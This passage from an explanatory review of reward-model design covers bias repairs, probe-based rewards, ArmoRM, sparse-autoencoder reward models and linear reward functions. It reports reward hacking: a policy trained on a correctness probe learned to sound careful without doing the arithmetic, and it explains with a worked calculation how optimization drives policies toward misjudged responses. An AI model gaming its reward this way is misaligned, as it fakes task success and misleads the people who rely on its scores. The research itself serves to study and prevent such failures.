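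They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. This is because two repaired models can agree on the whole set and still lead policies to produce different responses outside it. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out a shifted bias or a worse policy. They recommend testing a repair on at least two policies, using the repaired reward either to train them or to select among their responses, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

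### Retraining without a handle

Developers can retrain a reward model on targeted data without first finding where it represents the feature they want to correct. If a model rewards length, they can add comparisons in which the longer answer is wrong, and training will adjust the weights whether the model represents length along a line or a curve. Lee and colleagues similarly improved their robot grader by adding artificial failures to its training data.

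Retraining can also overcorrect. The developers of the newer models in the table curated their data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this caused the penalty on correct but wordy answers. That is plausible, but nobody compared versions of the same model with and without the curation.

Developers can also add more detailed labels. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training one backbone on both ordinary comparisons and ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. With 40,000 comparisons and about 20,000 rated responses, the comparison head scored 71.0 on RewardBench, against 64.2 without the ratings. The researchers also used each reward model to select the best of up to 405 responses, then scored the selections with a separate, larger reward model. As the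 number of responses grew, the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model's selections got worse, while those of the jointly trained model kept improving. The larger model was also learned, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

### A correctness probe as the reward

If a probe can read the intended quantity, one could reward the policy for a high reading. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this with a half-billion-parameter language model in a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. The model had to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and a program could check every answer exactly.

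They fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before it gave an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.982, so it scored a random correct solution above a random incorrect one 98.2% of the time. They then used the probe in several ways.

| Use of the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of 16 finished solutions | Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0% |
| Serve as the only reward | The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checker's fell from 0.57 to 0.32 |
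| Multiply the checker's score | First answers were 61.1% correct, against 58.3% with the checker alone |
| Choose 4 of every 8 solutions for training, with the checker as the reward | First answers were 59.8% correct, against 58.3% with the checker alone |

When the probe was the only reward, its score and the checker's stayed close for about 30 training steps, then diverged. In a second run from an earlier version of the model, they diverged almost immediately. The policy in that run had learned to write phrases like "let me" and "step by step". Its responses contained an average of 4.3 of the seven such markers the researchers counted, compared with 2.0 for the model trained with the checker, and the correlation between the count and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. The probe had learned from data in which careful-sounding reasoning was more often correct, and the policy learned to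 sound careful without doing the arithmetic.

The two training runs that combined the probe with the checker remained stable, but their small gains weren't significant in the more conservative analysis. Multiplying the scores limits the damage because the checker gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, however high the probe scores it. Both methods need an exact checker, which developers lack in the situations where they would most want to use a probe as the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe's readings only as the baseline that training subtracts from the rewards. This would leave the goal unchanged, but their case for it is theoretical.

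They also report that the probe's direction came to influence the model's answers after training on it. At one of the three strengths tested, adding the direction to the activations raised accuracy by 8.3 points more than adding a random direction. With roughly 100 test cases, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct and score 0.95 on a probe. One response in 1,000 is wrong but contains the right phrases and scores 0.99, and every other wrong response scores 0.05. The probe's AUROC is 0.998. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the response kept will be a misleading one only about 1.6% of the time.

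Training the policy on the probe is much riskier. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. With β = 0.005, the score gap of 0.04 multiplies the odds of a misleading response relative to a correct one by e^8, or about 3,000. Those odds go from 1 to 500 to about 6 to 1, and the policy's accuracy falls from 50% to 14%. The probe is still as accurate on the original responses, but the policy now mostly produces responses that the probe misjudges.

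A real policy can also find kinds of responses that were absent from the probe's training data, and the AUROC doesn't measure how well the probe handles those. In their runs, Yeung and Ramaswamy regularly updated the network that supplied the activations to match the policy, so training could also change what the probe was reading. A separate reward model with fixed weights would prevent that change, but the policy could still find responses unlike those in the probe's training data.

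Null-space projection has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Its corrected score includes a probe's output, so a policy can raise its score with responses whose length or confidence the probe measures incorrectly. Decoded positions worked well as a planning objective in TwoRoom, but the planner only chose among sampled action sequences and couldn't alter the world model.

### Nineteen ratings and a gate

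Developers can build the score from named parts instead of searching for them in a finished model. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They started from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, froze its backbone and used eight datasets to fit a linear regression from the last activation to each rating, so each of the 19 outputs is a linear probe.

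A small network called a gate takes the activation at the end of the prompt as input and gives each rating a nonnegative weight, with the weights summing to 1. The score is the weighted sum of the ratings. The gate can therefore give more weight to safety when a prompt invites harmful advice, and more to correctness when it is about algebra. Most of the ratings correlated with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on a reference dataset.

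ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. Some of the improvement may be due to extra data, since Zhang and colleagues count about 585,000 examples for ArmoRM's ratings and a million for its gate. Their own 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM on the benchmark's four main categories with only 20,000 rated responses, after they trained the backbone on comparisons and ratings together.

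An auditor can see how much each predicted rating contributed to a score, which a single reward direction doesn't show. But the output named "honesty" predicts the honesty ratings in a dataset, and whatever influenced those ratings can influence the output too. The need for a verbosity correction shows that verbosity had such an influence. The correction guarantees zero correlation with verbosity only on the reference data, and a policy trained on ArmoRM may write quite different text.

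### Scores built from sparse features

SARM, the model described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, has much smaller parts. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations halfway through a language model and discarded the layers above. The score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features:

r = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_M w_M,

where z_i is the activity of feature i and w_i is its weight. In the version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, M is 65,536, but at most 192 features are active for any one response. Every score is therefore a sum of at most 192 terms, each of which an auditor can inspect.

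That version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. ArmoRM scored 66.5 and the older Skywork model that Nadaf examined scored 71.8, so making the model readable didn't leave it less accurate than either. The newer Skywork model in Puri and Prakash's experiments scored 83.8, though differences in training data could account for much of that gap. When SARM's developers replaced the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size and retrained the model, it scored 68.4, so the learned features helped, but the model did fairly well without them.

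The developers can also adjust the reward model directly by changing its feature weights. They multiplied the weight of one safety feature, which raised the scores of safe responses to safety prompts and left other scores largely unchanged. This change can't affect the score of a response for which the feature is inactive, so the test mainly shows that the feature is selective.

The feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o wrote them after seeing texts that activated each feature. It said one feature with a positive weight related to ethical considerations, but the examples include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy might activate that feature with a polite closing line. The developers also trained the layers below the autoencoder on preferences while keeping its encoder fixed. Training could therefore change which inputs activate a feature, including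 in ways that the texts shown to GPT-4o didn't reveal.

*SparseRM* selects 256 features from an autoencoder, 128 that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. It takes the inner product of an activation with each feature's direction. Instead of adding up the features' contributions, it passes the 256 results to a small nonlinear network, which produces the score. An auditor can read the inputs, but the effect of each input on the score depends on the others.

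With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, this model chose the better response in 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% of pairs on three tests of safety and truthfulness. With random directions in place of the selected ones, the figures were 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the selected directions represent what their names suggest. A version that used the whole activation did very slightly better on two of the tests and equally well on the third. However, when the developers used the model to filter training data for a policy, the sparse version gave gains of 0.3 to 1.2 points over the full activation.

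### Rewards that are linear in measured quantities

The most readable design avoids learned features altogether. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose that designers list what they want, choose measurable variables that capture it, and use

R = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n.

For a car, the variables could be the trip's duration, its cost and its peak acceleration. "Linear" refers only to how the variables combine, so a designer who wants a reward to depend on squared distance can include squared distance as a variable.

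People's choices then determine the weights. If someone prefers a trip that is 10 minutes shorter and costs $3 more, they must value 10 minutes at more than $3, which rules out any weights that imply otherwise. The method chooses each new comparison to cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half, so the number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of variables. The proof assumes consistent answers. A single mistake can exclude the true weights, and later questions cannot recover them. The proposal is theoretical, so it has no measured accuracy to compare with the other designs.

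For a simulated robot, this removes the need to find distance inside a network, because the simulator supplies the distance and the designer sets its weight. A real robot has to estimate distance from its cameras, and a policy may learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. Shi and Knox suggest using several proxies, so that a policy can't easily game all of them without doing the task.

An exact measurement doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. If a designer's formula rewarded only a small horizontal distance between toy and towel, it would give full marks to a toy held above the towel, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. But the designer could see from the formula that height is missing.
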